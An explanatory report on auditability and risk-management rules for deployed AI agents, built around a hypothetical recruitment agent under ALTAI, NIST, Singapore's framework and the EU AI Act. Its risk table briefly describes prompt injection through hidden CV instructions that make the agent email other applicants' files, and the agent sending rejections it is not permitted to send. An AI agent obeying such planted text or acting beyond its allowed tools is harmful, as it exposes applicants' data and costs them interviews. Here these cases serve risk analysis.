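# Auditability and risk management requirements for deployed AI agents

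## What the terms mean and what the guidelines ask for

Auditability and risk management are two requirements that guidelines and laws place on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Auditability means that people other than the developers can examine how a system was made, what data went into it and what it has done since its release. Risk management means that the organisations behind a system keep identifying and reducing the harm it could cause for as long as it is in use. Auditors work from records that risk management produces, and a company's account of its own risks is hard to believe when no outsider can check it. In Europe, both requirements began in voluntary guidelines and have since become law.

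### An example: the recruitment agent

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment agent, a chat program for hiring, on a language model it licenses from a large AI developer. The company sells the agent under its own name. An employer with offices in the EU and New York City uses it to interview 20,000 applicants a year.

The agent asks each applicant in writing about experience, skills and availability, chooses its own follow-up questions and gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100. The employer sets a cut-off, and the agent offers everyone who scores above it an interview with a human recruiter. Its four software tools let it read application files, write scores and summaries into the employer's applicant database, book slots in recruiters' calendars and send email to applicants. It cannot make job offers. Recruiters decide whom to hire, but they seldom look at anyone below the cut-off,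 so in practice a low score ends an application.

### Agents, providers and deployers

A conversational agent is a program that interacts with people in natural language, by text or voice. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The recruitment agent is both. A chatbot that only answers staff questions about parental leave is a conversational agent but not an AI agent.

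Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on the definition of "AI agent". Most agents plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal set by a user. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it can do with its tools and permissions) from its autonomy (how much it chooses its own steps). The recruitment agent has a small action-space but a fair amount of autonomy in the interview, where it chooses the questions and the score.

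Under EU law, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. Here the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer; an employer that built its own agent would be both. The Singaporean guide also uses the terms "system providers" and "deployers", but for positions in a supply chain, without the EU's legal duties.

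### Audit, traceability and risk

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire from the European Commission's advisory High-Level Expert Group on AI, defines an audit as "an independent examination of some required properties of an entity", which may be a company, a product or a piece of software. The same group elsewhere refers to "internal and external auditors", although an internal auditor is not independent in the usual sense. An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion, by a party that did not build, sell or operate the system. When the employer's own compliance staff review the recruitment agent's scores, they are doing an internal audit.

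Auditability means that internal or external auditors can examine a system's algorithms, data, design process and actions, whether or not anyone has ever audited it. The group's glossary covers only algorithms, data and design processes. For a system with tools, the definition should also include actions, because an auditor who had only the model and its training data could not find out which applicants the recruitment agent rejected last March.

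Traceability is the ability to follow an output or action back to the data, model version, instructions and people behind it. It relies heavily on logs, which are automatic records of events during a system's operation. If an applicant asks why an agent scored her 41, the employer needs the interview transcript, the application file as the agent read it, and the scoring instructions and model version it used. If the provider has since replaced the model, repeating the interview will only show how the new model scores her.

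In IMDA's guide, risk is a function of likelihood and impact, meaning how probable a harm is and how bad it would be. A double-booked calendar slot may be common, but anyone can fix it in a minute. A mistaken low score is worse, because the applicant loses the job and probably never learns why. At 20,000 interviews a year, a 1% error rate affects 200 people. Residual risk is what remains after the provider and deployer have taken their precautions. A risk management system is the documented, repeated process of identifying, estimating, evaluating, reducing and monitoring a system's risks throughout its life. It consists mostly of people, meetings and files, and only partly of software.

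### Where the pairing comes from

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 as an independent advisory body. The group published a first draft of its ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The final text defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements for it: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

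Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists four parts of accountability in the 2019 Guidelines: auditability, minimisation and reporting of negative impact, trade-offs, and redress. The Guidelines ended with a trial assessment list, which organisations tested in the second half of 2019. After fifty in-depth interviews and two public questionnaires, the group issued the final list, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. Accountability was still the seventh requirement in ALTAI, but it had only two headings, "Auditability" and "Risk Management".

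Reporting, trade-offs and redress moved under "Risk Management", which gives that heading an unusual meaning. The High-Level Expert Group on AI put the estimation of risks, which an engineer would expect to find there, under the second requirement, technical robustness and safety. There it asks whether the organisation has defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use of the system. The questions under accountability concern who oversees that work, who can complain and who records the decisions, so a company could answer them without estimating any risks.

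### ALTAI's questions on accountability

One of the two questions the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks under "Auditability" is whether the organisation has set up mechanisms that make auditing easier, such as a traceable development process, records of where the training data came from, and logs of what the system does and its effects. Under the transparency requirement, the group asks in more detail whether the organisation can trace which data, and which model or rules, led to a given decision, whether it logs decisions, and whether it keeps checking the quality of the inputs and outputs. The provider of the recruitment agent could probably answer yes to most of these questions. The training data records may be difficult to get, because the developer of the underlying model holds them and may not want to share them.

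The group also asks whether independent third parties can audit the system. It wants this to be possible for every application that affects fundamental rights, including hiring, because applicants have a right not to suffer discrimination. Contracts matter here as much as engineering, because auditors can't use even good logs if the licence terms deny them access. The group adds that auditability need not require a company to publish its trade secrets. The company could instead show them to an auditor in confidence.

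Under "Risk Management" there are six questions, some with follow-ups:

- Did the organisation plan for outside guidance or third-party auditing, and does the outsiders' involvement continue after development? An auditor who examined the recruitment agent in January has not seen the model that replaced the old one in June.
- Did it organise risk training, and does the training cover the law that applies to the system?
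- Did it consider an AI ethics review board or something similar? The glossary describes a mixed group of people, free of economic influence, with enough authority and information to do the job.
- Does it have a process to monitor continuously how well the system meets the rest of the list, and to document conflicts between requirements and explain the trade-offs? Full interview transcripts, for instance, help traceability and hurt privacy. The employer has to settle how long it keeps them and write down its reasons.
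- Can suppliers, users, applicants, workers and other third parties report weaknesses, risks or biases, and do their reports lead to changes in risk management? The group also calls for the protection of whistle-blowers, trade unions and others who raise legitimate concerns.
- Where the system can harm individuals, has the organisation provided "redress by design"?

Redress by design refers to fallback systems and procedures, in place from the design phase, that let an organisation detect and correct "the wrong decisions taken by a perfectly functioning system". For example, the recruitment agent might give a low score to an applicant who spent six years caring for a parent, even though every component worked as intended, and no error alarm would go off. Redress by design would give that applicant a way to reach a human recruiter that was in place before the first complaint.

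An organisation could say yes to all eight questions and still manage its risks badly, because so much depends on how it interprets them. The group sets no thresholds, so the organisation decides how much residual risk is too much, or how large a gap between men's and women's average scores should stop a release. The group calls for continuous monitoring but sets no interval for audits, so an employer that commissioned one in 2021 and none since could still cite it. The group also doesn't say what qualifies an auditor, who should choose and pay one, or what criteria the audit should use. Some of the wording is very easy to satisfy. An organisation that discussed an ethics board at one meeting and decided against it could still answer yes to "Did you consider establishing" one.

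A provider that answers "no" to an ALTAI question does not have to tell anyone or delay a release. Users of the online version get recommendations and a chart of how well their system meets the seven requirements. According to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, these results rest on the organisation's own assessment and serve only to show where it could improve. The High-Level Expert Group on AI called ALTAI a self-assessment tool and invited organisations to pick the questions relevant to them. It did not guarantee that a system that did well on the list would meet the requirements.

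### Two other voluntary frameworks

The nearest equivalent in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, also voluntary, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released in January 2023. Instead of questions like the European group's, it describes activities, sorted into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to an unsigned summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, governing means building a culture of risk management, mapping means establishing the context and describing the risks, measuring means analysing and assessing them, and managing means setting priorities and acting. The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

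For the recruitment agent, mapping would include noticing that recruiters ignore everyone below the cut-off, and measuring would include comparing scores between groups of applicants. NIST's approach is closer to an engineer's idea of risk management than ALTAI's accountability questions are, though an organisation still decides how much risk to accept. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces text or images. The profile lists twelve risks, including confabulation (confident false statements), harmful bias and problems in how people and AI systems work together.

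NIST confirms that it is revising version 1.0 of the framework, as the White House ordered in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies that use the framework, predicts that the revision will remove some language and keep the four functions. NIST had not published the new text by early December 2026, so organisations that follow the framework still use the 2023 version.

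Singapore's framework is the newest of the three and the only one designed for agents from the start. The government presented it at Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The advice falls under four headings: assess and limit the risks at the outset, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly.

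IMDA gives practical detail that ALTAI lacks. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that an organisation can tell which agent did what and who answers for it. As a rule of thumb, an agent should never have wider permissions than the person who authorises it. Where possible, organisations should block prohibited actions in the software rather than only instruct the agent to avoid them. They should keep records of failures that nobody can delete. They should also check the human supervisors, because a reviewer who almost never overrides the agent, or who approves its proposals within seconds, may have stopped reading them.

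The guide also includes cases that companies supplied about themselves. Dayos, a business software firm, rated every type of internal IT request by how much damage an error would do, whether the error could be undone and whether a human could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. ALTAI leaves each organisation to devise graded rules like these.

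A second case resembles the invented employer's recruitment agent. X0PA sells AI agents for hiring and says that human recruiters approve both the shortlist and the final selection. It teaches its customers that the agents can misread unconventional careers and are less certain about candidates with little structured data. The invented employer uses an automatic cut-off to make the shortlist, with no human check. IMDA would not tell the employer whether this is acceptable. In its view, some risk always remains, and each organisation must judge for itself whether that risk is tolerable.

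### Objections to "trustworthy AI" and to voluntary lists

Some critics thought that the European expert group had started from the wrong concept. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, published by the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Michele Loi, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, and several co-authors responded to the group's draft of December 2018. They asked what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether the thing to be trusted is the software or the people behind it. They also pointed out that 24 of the group's 52 seats went to business and five to civil society.

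Their central argument is that trusting someone partly means relying on them without checking, or without feeling any need to check. A framework that promises trust but requires logs, documentation and audits therefore seems to be about something else. But job applicants cannot inspect the recruitment agent, so somebody competent has to inspect it for them if they are to rely on it sensibly. Loi accepts that transparency can play this supporting role. The objection therefore applies more to the label than to the two requirements, which would be just as useful in a document about reliable or lawful AI.

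Other points in the response are harder to dismiss. Loi asks whether a model is still the same system after its provider retrains it, and whether people's trust in the old one carries over. This matters for audits because a conclusion about one version may be false of the next. The response also notes that detailed records can conflict with privacy, trade secrets and security, and asks how anyone would ensure that organisations follow the rules on traceability and auditability. A year and a half later, ALTAI addressed some of these concerns. It said that organisations should document their trade-offs and that auditability does not oblige them to publish intellectual property. It offered nothing on enforcement, which a voluntary questionnaire could hardly provide.

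Voluntary lists are also open to empty compliance, in which an organisation fills in the form and changes nothing. ALTAI's design exposes it to this because the organisation that wants a good result also gives the answers, and nobody verifies them. It is reasonable to suspect empty compliance, but its frequency is unknown. The pilot collected opinions about the list, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI offered no data on whether the systems of organisations that completed it became any safer.

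Defenders of the Guidelines reply that the document helped prepare for legislation. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, described the effort in the subtitle of *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "a continuous journey towards an appropriate governance framework for AI". The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly supports this view. Its preamble refers to the 2019 Guidelines, and it requires providers of high-risk systems, a category that covers recruitment, to have a risk management system and automatic logging. The group had also asked about independent third parties, but under the Act the provider of a hiring tool can generally carry out the required assessment itself.

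## Working out which requirements apply to an agent

The rules that cover an agent depend on what it is for, who provides and deploys it, where people use it, and how large the system and the companies behind it are. The main duties in the EU's AI Act, including risk management and logging, apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on what its provider intends it to do.

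### What is the agent for?

Article 6 of the Act defines two kinds of high-risk system. The first is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second is a standalone system with a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits (including credit), law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area count. For example, a program that explains company policy to new staff is used in employment but normally isn't high-risk.

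A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the fullest official explanation of the test. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, will probably use the guidelines as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

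The recruitment agent is an easy case. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks the applicants to determine who gets an interview. Such a system is high-risk even if it doesn't make the hiring decision, as long as it appreciably influences it. Having a recruiter sign off every rejection would not change the classification because, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out, human involvement does not change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight as a reason its system is not high-risk.

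### Does the exemption for minor tasks apply?

A provider can exempt a system that has an Annex III use if the system is meant only to do one of these things:

- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
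- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files or looking up the relevant law.

The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. A preparatory tool may supply general information, but it does not qualify for the exemption if it evaluates a particular person or makes a recommendation about them. A program that arranges CVs in a searchable database can therefore be exempt, but not one that scores each CV for suitability.

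Profiling rules out the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work or reliability. Even a tool that only checks a company's hiring decisions for inconsistencies loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in doing so. The recruitment agent profiles every applicant, so its provider could not use the exemption even if it successfully argued that the score was only preparatory.

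The European Commission treats linked components as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, and it expressly applies this to agentic systems. A provider therefore cannot exempt one of those components just by making it a separate program. Interview scheduling on its own is one of the Commission's examples of an exempt task, but in the recruitment agent the score determines who may book a slot, so the scheduler is part of the high-risk system. A separate calendar program that recruiters used for candidates they had chosen themselves could remain outside that system.

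The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It has to write down its reasons before it markets the system and enter the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley. The high-risk duties don't apply to exempt systems, so a provider that wrongly exempts its product might keep no logs and run no risk management. Authorities can demand the written assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Because they don't approve exemptions in advance, the database is important as a list of systems that they, and employers considering buying a tool, can question.

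### Who provides it, and who deploys it?

The provider, here the software company, has most of the duties. But under Article 25 of the Act, the employer would become a provider itself if it did any of the following:

- **Rebranding.** The employer puts its own name or trademark on the recruitment agent. Its contract with the software company may allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification.** The employer changes the agent substantially and it remains high-risk. Replacing the scoring model with one trained on the employer's own past hires would probably count.
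- **Repurposing.** The employer takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose. For example, it might start using its parental-leave chatbot to assess which staff deserve promotion.

The original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original company does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

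The Omnibus also strengthens the provider's position with its suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and the developer of the model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Authorities can fine companies that break either rule. This should make it easier for the recruitment agent's provider to get records from the language model's developer, although much will depend on their contract.

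It is still unclear how much change amounts to a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that AI systems change frequently because their underlying technology does. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Until the guidelines appear, an employer that rewrites the agent's scoring instructions every few months can't be sure when it becomes a provider.

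### Where do people use it, and how large is it?

The Act covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, as Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. According to Cooley, it also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. A software company in Texas could not avoid the Act by having the employer's American office sign the contract. For jobs in New York City, the employer must also follow a city law requiring an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools.

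The agent's classification as high-risk does not depend on whether it scores 20 applicants a year or 20,000. Scale does matter under some other laws. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments and audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and several US states regulate frontier developers, which they define by training compute and revenue.

Small and medium-sized providers may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the Omnibus extends this option to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are companies with fewer than 750 staff and either an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

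If the same corporate group makes both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the agent. The recruitment agent runs on another company's model, so a national authority would normally supervise it.

### When do the duties start?

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include the recruitment agent, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Some duties already apply. Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had to take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, and since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system.

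The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so if the provider lawfully sells the recruitment agent to one employer in October 2027, it can sell identical copies to a hundred others in 2028 without any of the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline already in the original Act.

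What counts as a significant change is also unclear. Orrick equates it with a substantial modification. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union says both that the design must remain "unchanged" and that a "significant change" triggers the full duties. Replacing the recruitment agent's language model could well be significant, since it may change every score. A correction to the interview instructions is harder to classify. The rule gives providers a reason to release products before December 2027 and perhaps to delay improvements after that.

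### The argument over the delay

The European Union gave two main reasons for the postponement. The technical standards and guidance companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. Companies would have had to show compliance without an agreed benchmark, at a higher cost than lawmakers had expected. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, and the Commission's delay in issuing its guidelines helped to speed the law through.

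This argument is fair but has limits, because harmonised standards are optional. Providers can comply without them, although doing so is uncertain and expensive. For example, a provider does not need a European standard to keep logs or to compare men's and women's scores.

Some early criticism of the Commission's November 2025 proposal concerned uncertainty for business. The proposal tied the start of the rules to the readiness of standards and guidance, and would have let the Commission bring the date forward at six months' notice for stand-alone systems. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that companies would face a shifting deadline. Ireland asked for fixed extensions for the same reason, in comments circulated by the Council of the European Union (2026). The final law addresses this objection by setting fixed dates.

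The 16-month postponement does nothing for the people these systems assess. At 20,000 interviews a year, the recruitment agent will conduct up to about 26,700 in that time, some of them in New York. Data protection and discrimination law still cover the European applicants, but during the postponement the AI Act doesn't require the provider to keep the logs that could help them prove a case. Because of the exception for existing systems, the postponement could last much longer than 16 months for an agent whose design stays the same.

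### A retailer's chatbot

Suppose a shop's website has a chatbot that tracks parcels, explains the returns policy and can issue small refunds. Annex III doesn't list this kind of customer service, so the chatbot isn't high-risk. The provider therefore doesn't need an exemption and doesn't need to register it.

The main duty is to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content so that others can detect it, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Providers of systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to do so. The European Commission (2026) mentions both chatbots and AI agents in its announcement of the final transparency guidelines. The guidelines include specific wording on agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's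 *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

One new feature can change the classification. If the shop lets customers pay in instalments and has the chatbot judge whether they can afford it, the chatbot is assessing creditworthiness, which is listed in Annex III. A shop that adds this feature to a chatbot it bought may also become the chatbot's provider.

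### A general assistant with a high-risk task

It is harder to work out which requirements apply when the owner of a small firm uploads 30 CVs to a general-purpose assistant and asks it whom to interview. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use. Lawyers and officials do not entirely agree about who has the provider's duties in this situation.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that a firm that chooses what an AI assistant is used for may take on a provider's obligations if it chooses a high-risk use. The firm would then need a risk management system and a conformity assessment for software that it did not build and cannot inspect.

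The other answer is the developer. The European Commission says in its draft that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk from the start. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider advertises the system for those same uses. On this reading, the owner has not changed the assistant's purpose, and the firm is only a deployer. DLA Piper describes this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed assistants are high-risk, and adds that it may be hard to rebut because many developers openly advertise their products for human resources and recruitment.

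The developer's marketing would therefore often settle the matter, but the Commission's reading is open to challenge. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as falling outside a system's intended purpose. Yet the Commission gives special weight to whether a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable when it decides what the intended purpose includes. A developer could argue in court that this turns foreseeable misuse into intended use. The Commission could answer that a company that sells an assistant for every kind of office work does intend it for hiring, even if the small print excludes that use.

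Developers have a good reason to exclude high-risk uses clearly and in all their materials, because this can keep them out of the high-risk category and free them from the duty to help customers who ignore the exclusion. The small firm would then have the provider's duties but no right to the documentation it needs to fulfil them, and its owner probably would not know that any of these rules applied.

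### Why general-purpose agents fit the categories badly

The AI Act's approach works best for software with one job. A credit-scoring program does the same thing every day, and its provider can foresee most of what might go wrong. An agent with access to email, files, a calendar and a staff database might summarise a sales meeting in the morning and compare candidates for promotion in the afternoon. The legal duties may change between those two tasks even though the software does not. If nobody turned on logging in the morning because the law did not require it, there may be no record of the afternoon's work either.

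It is also harder to work out which requirements apply when an agent chooses its own steps. A manager might ask an agent to "help fill this vacancy", expecting a job advertisement, and the agent might go on to rank the applicants, which the manager never requested and the developer never advertised as a function. The Commission's rule on linked components does not settle this case, because it applies only where the components together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

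The range of possible actions is also growing quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for one common protocol. A rising share of these tools let agents act, not just read. The paper, which reviews 89 sources, argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge afterwards. It found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

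Surapani and colleagues examine each tool call an agent makes. They write about security, but their approach suggests an alternative to classifying agents by purpose. Duties could instead depend on what an agent can do, which is close to what Singapore's guide calls its action-space. The retailer's chatbot would then have to log every refund it issued, even though customer service is not a high-risk use. The AI Act as it stands does not require logs or audits for most conversational agents, including many that can spend money or change records.

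The European Commission defends this narrower approach, a closed list of uses, as a way to spare most systems an unnecessary burden. Few people would want a full conformity assessment for a chatbot that gives out opening hours. The Commission must also review the list every year and can add uses that meet the Act's conditions, but a longer list would still classify systems by purpose. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a set of codes for the technologies that assessment bodies are qualified to examine, but attaches no separate duties to it.

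### The main regimes compared

The table covers the AI Act and the other laws mentioned above. Several of them can apply to the same agent. For example, the recruitment agent already has to meet the EU's disclosure duty and New York City's audit requirement, and the high-risk rules may also apply to it from December 2027.

| Regime | Trigger | Who must comply | Outside audit? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
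| AI Act, high-risk uses (Annex III) | The intended purpose is on the list, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and no exemption applies | Provider, with lighter duties for the deployer | Generally no; the provider assesses its own system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk products (Annex I) | The AI system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment | Provider, with lighter duties for the deployer | Often a third-party assessment under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
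| AI Act, exempt systems | The use is in Annex III, but the system does only a minor task and no profiling | Provider, which must document and register the exemption | No | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, transparency | The system interacts with people or generates content | Mainly the provider; the deployer for some content, such as deepfakes | No | 2 August 2026; for marking by older systems, 2 December 2026 |
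| Digital Services Act | The Commission designates a service as a very large online platform or search engine | The company that runs the service | Yes, every year | Four months after designation |
| New York City hiring law | An automated tool substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions in the city | Employer or employment agency | Yes, a bias audit every year | Enforcement since 5 July 2023 |
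| US state frontier laws | Training compute and, for the heavier duties, revenue | Frontier developer | Depends on the state | 1 January 2026 in California; later elsewhere |

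## Identifying and rating an agent's risks

Once a provider knows that its system is high-risk, it has to work out whom the system could harm and how. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for this purpose. The provider first lists the risks and estimates how probable and serious each one is. It then decides which risks it can accept and reduces the others, but it can only reduce risks it has listed.

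### What Article 9 requires

Like Singapore's guide, the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Many companies are used to another definition, in which risk is the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an expected result. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of webinar slides, contrasts the two. A wrongly rejected applicant poses little risk to the software company that sells the recruitment agent, since she will probably never discover the mistake or sue over it. But she may miss out on a job because of it, and Article 9 covers that risk to her.

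The European Commission found that two international standards, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, don't match the Act's definition and focus more on the organisation than on the product. A provider that already follows one of them will probably still need a separate analysis of the risks to applicants.

Under Article 9, which the Omnibus left unchanged, the provider must:

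- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise under intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that come to light from monitoring after release;
- adopt measures to deal with the risks it has identified.

The identification step mentions only intended use, and the step on measures refers back to that step, so a provider could argue that it must estimate the risks of misuse but need not reduce them. A later paragraph of the same article, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, makes this argument hard to defend because it requires the provider to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps. It is safer to consider misuse from the identification step onward.

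Foreseeable misuse can come from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. With a recruitment agent, for example, an employer might use old interview scores to decide whom to make redundant. Applicants might have a chatbot write their answers, or hide instructions to the agent in their CVs.

The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving customers technical information. The effect of automated interviews on recruiters' jobs would probably fall outside it. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if the employer recruits apprentices of 16 or 17.

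All these duties fall on the provider. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, notes in its non-binding *Risk management guideline* (2025) that Article 9 sets no requirements for deployers. This is difficult in practice because the employer chooses the cut-off, and only the employer can see that recruiters ignore everyone below it. The provider must consider the context in which it expects customers to use the system, so it should ask them how they use the scores.

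Few organisations seem to have done this kind of analysis before the Act. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about systems in five countries. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical faults and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. Nobody interviewed about employment systems mentioned the right to engage in work, although it is an obvious concern for a rejected applicant. The interviews ended in early 2025, when many of these organisations were still waiting for guidance, so practice may have improved since.

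### From hazard to harm

The most detailed method so far is in *AI Risk Management* (2026), draft standard prEN 18228, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026. Comments on the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), were due by 11 November. The text may still change, and following it does not yet give a provider a presumption of compliance.

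The draft adapts an approach from product safety. According to *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), by the German engineering association VDE, the draft's main addition to the medical-device standard ISO 14971 is that providers must assess possible violations of fundamental rights as well as physical dangers. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) adds that the draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

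CEN-CENELEC would have the provider start by describing the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The provider then looks for characteristics that could create risk, such as the recruitment agent's ability to send email. It uses these to trace a chain from hazard to risk scenario to hazardous situation to harm. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm only after that.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. A risk scenario is the course of events through which a hazard affects someone. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a companion draft on logging, repeats this definition and explains that the interference may be psychological or economic and counts even if the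 person is unaware of it.

The table applies the chain to four hazards of the recruitment agent.

| Hazard | Risk scenario | Hazardous situation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mistakes unidiomatic language for lack of skill | A nurse describes ten years' experience in short, simple sentences, and the agent scores her 15 points too low | Her application is below the cut-off, where recruiters seldom look | She loses the chance of a job, possibly through discrimination |
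| The agent makes up job conditions | It tells an applicant that the job involves night shifts | He believes this while deciding whether to continue | He withdraws from a job he could have done |
| The email tool sends whatever the agent writes | The calendar is full, and the agent emails a rejection, which only recruiters may do | An applicant who scored above the cut-off thinks the employer has turned her down | She loses the interview she was due |
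| The agent obeys instructions in application files | Hidden text in a false applicant's CV tells it to email him everyone else's files | A stranger has the files of 1,000 people | Their privacy is violated, and some may suffer fraud |

Separating the links shows several places to intervene. The provider could train the agent to judge simple sentences more fairly, or the employer could have recruiters read the applications just below the cut-off, which would give the nurse a chance even if the agent still misread her application.

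The chain also helps separate harm to people from harm to the company. Someone who hides an instruction in a CV is more likely to want a high score than other people's files. If the agent follows the instruction, the company wastes half an hour interviewing a weak candidate. That matters under Article 9 only if someone else is harmed, for instance another applicant who misses an interview because the slots run out.

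AESIA recommends a different starting point, closer to cybersecurity. The provider lists the system's components, such as its training data, then the threats to each component and the weaknesses that a threat could exploit. This can work for bias too, as in AESIA's example of a group under-represented in the training data. But a provider that thinks mainly about attackers could easily overlook the nurse's case, which involved no attack. In the European draft, a threat to the system is a hazard only if it is itself a source of harm.

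### The recruitment agent's risk register

An organisation records its risks and their ratings in a risk register. AESIA suggests rating probability from 1 (unlikely) to 3 (very likely) and impact from 1 (very low) to 5 (critical), then multiplying the two. In its example, a system that recommends staff for promotion has no access controls on its training data. A leak of employees' personal data gets 3 for probability and 4 for impact, so it scores 12 out of 15.

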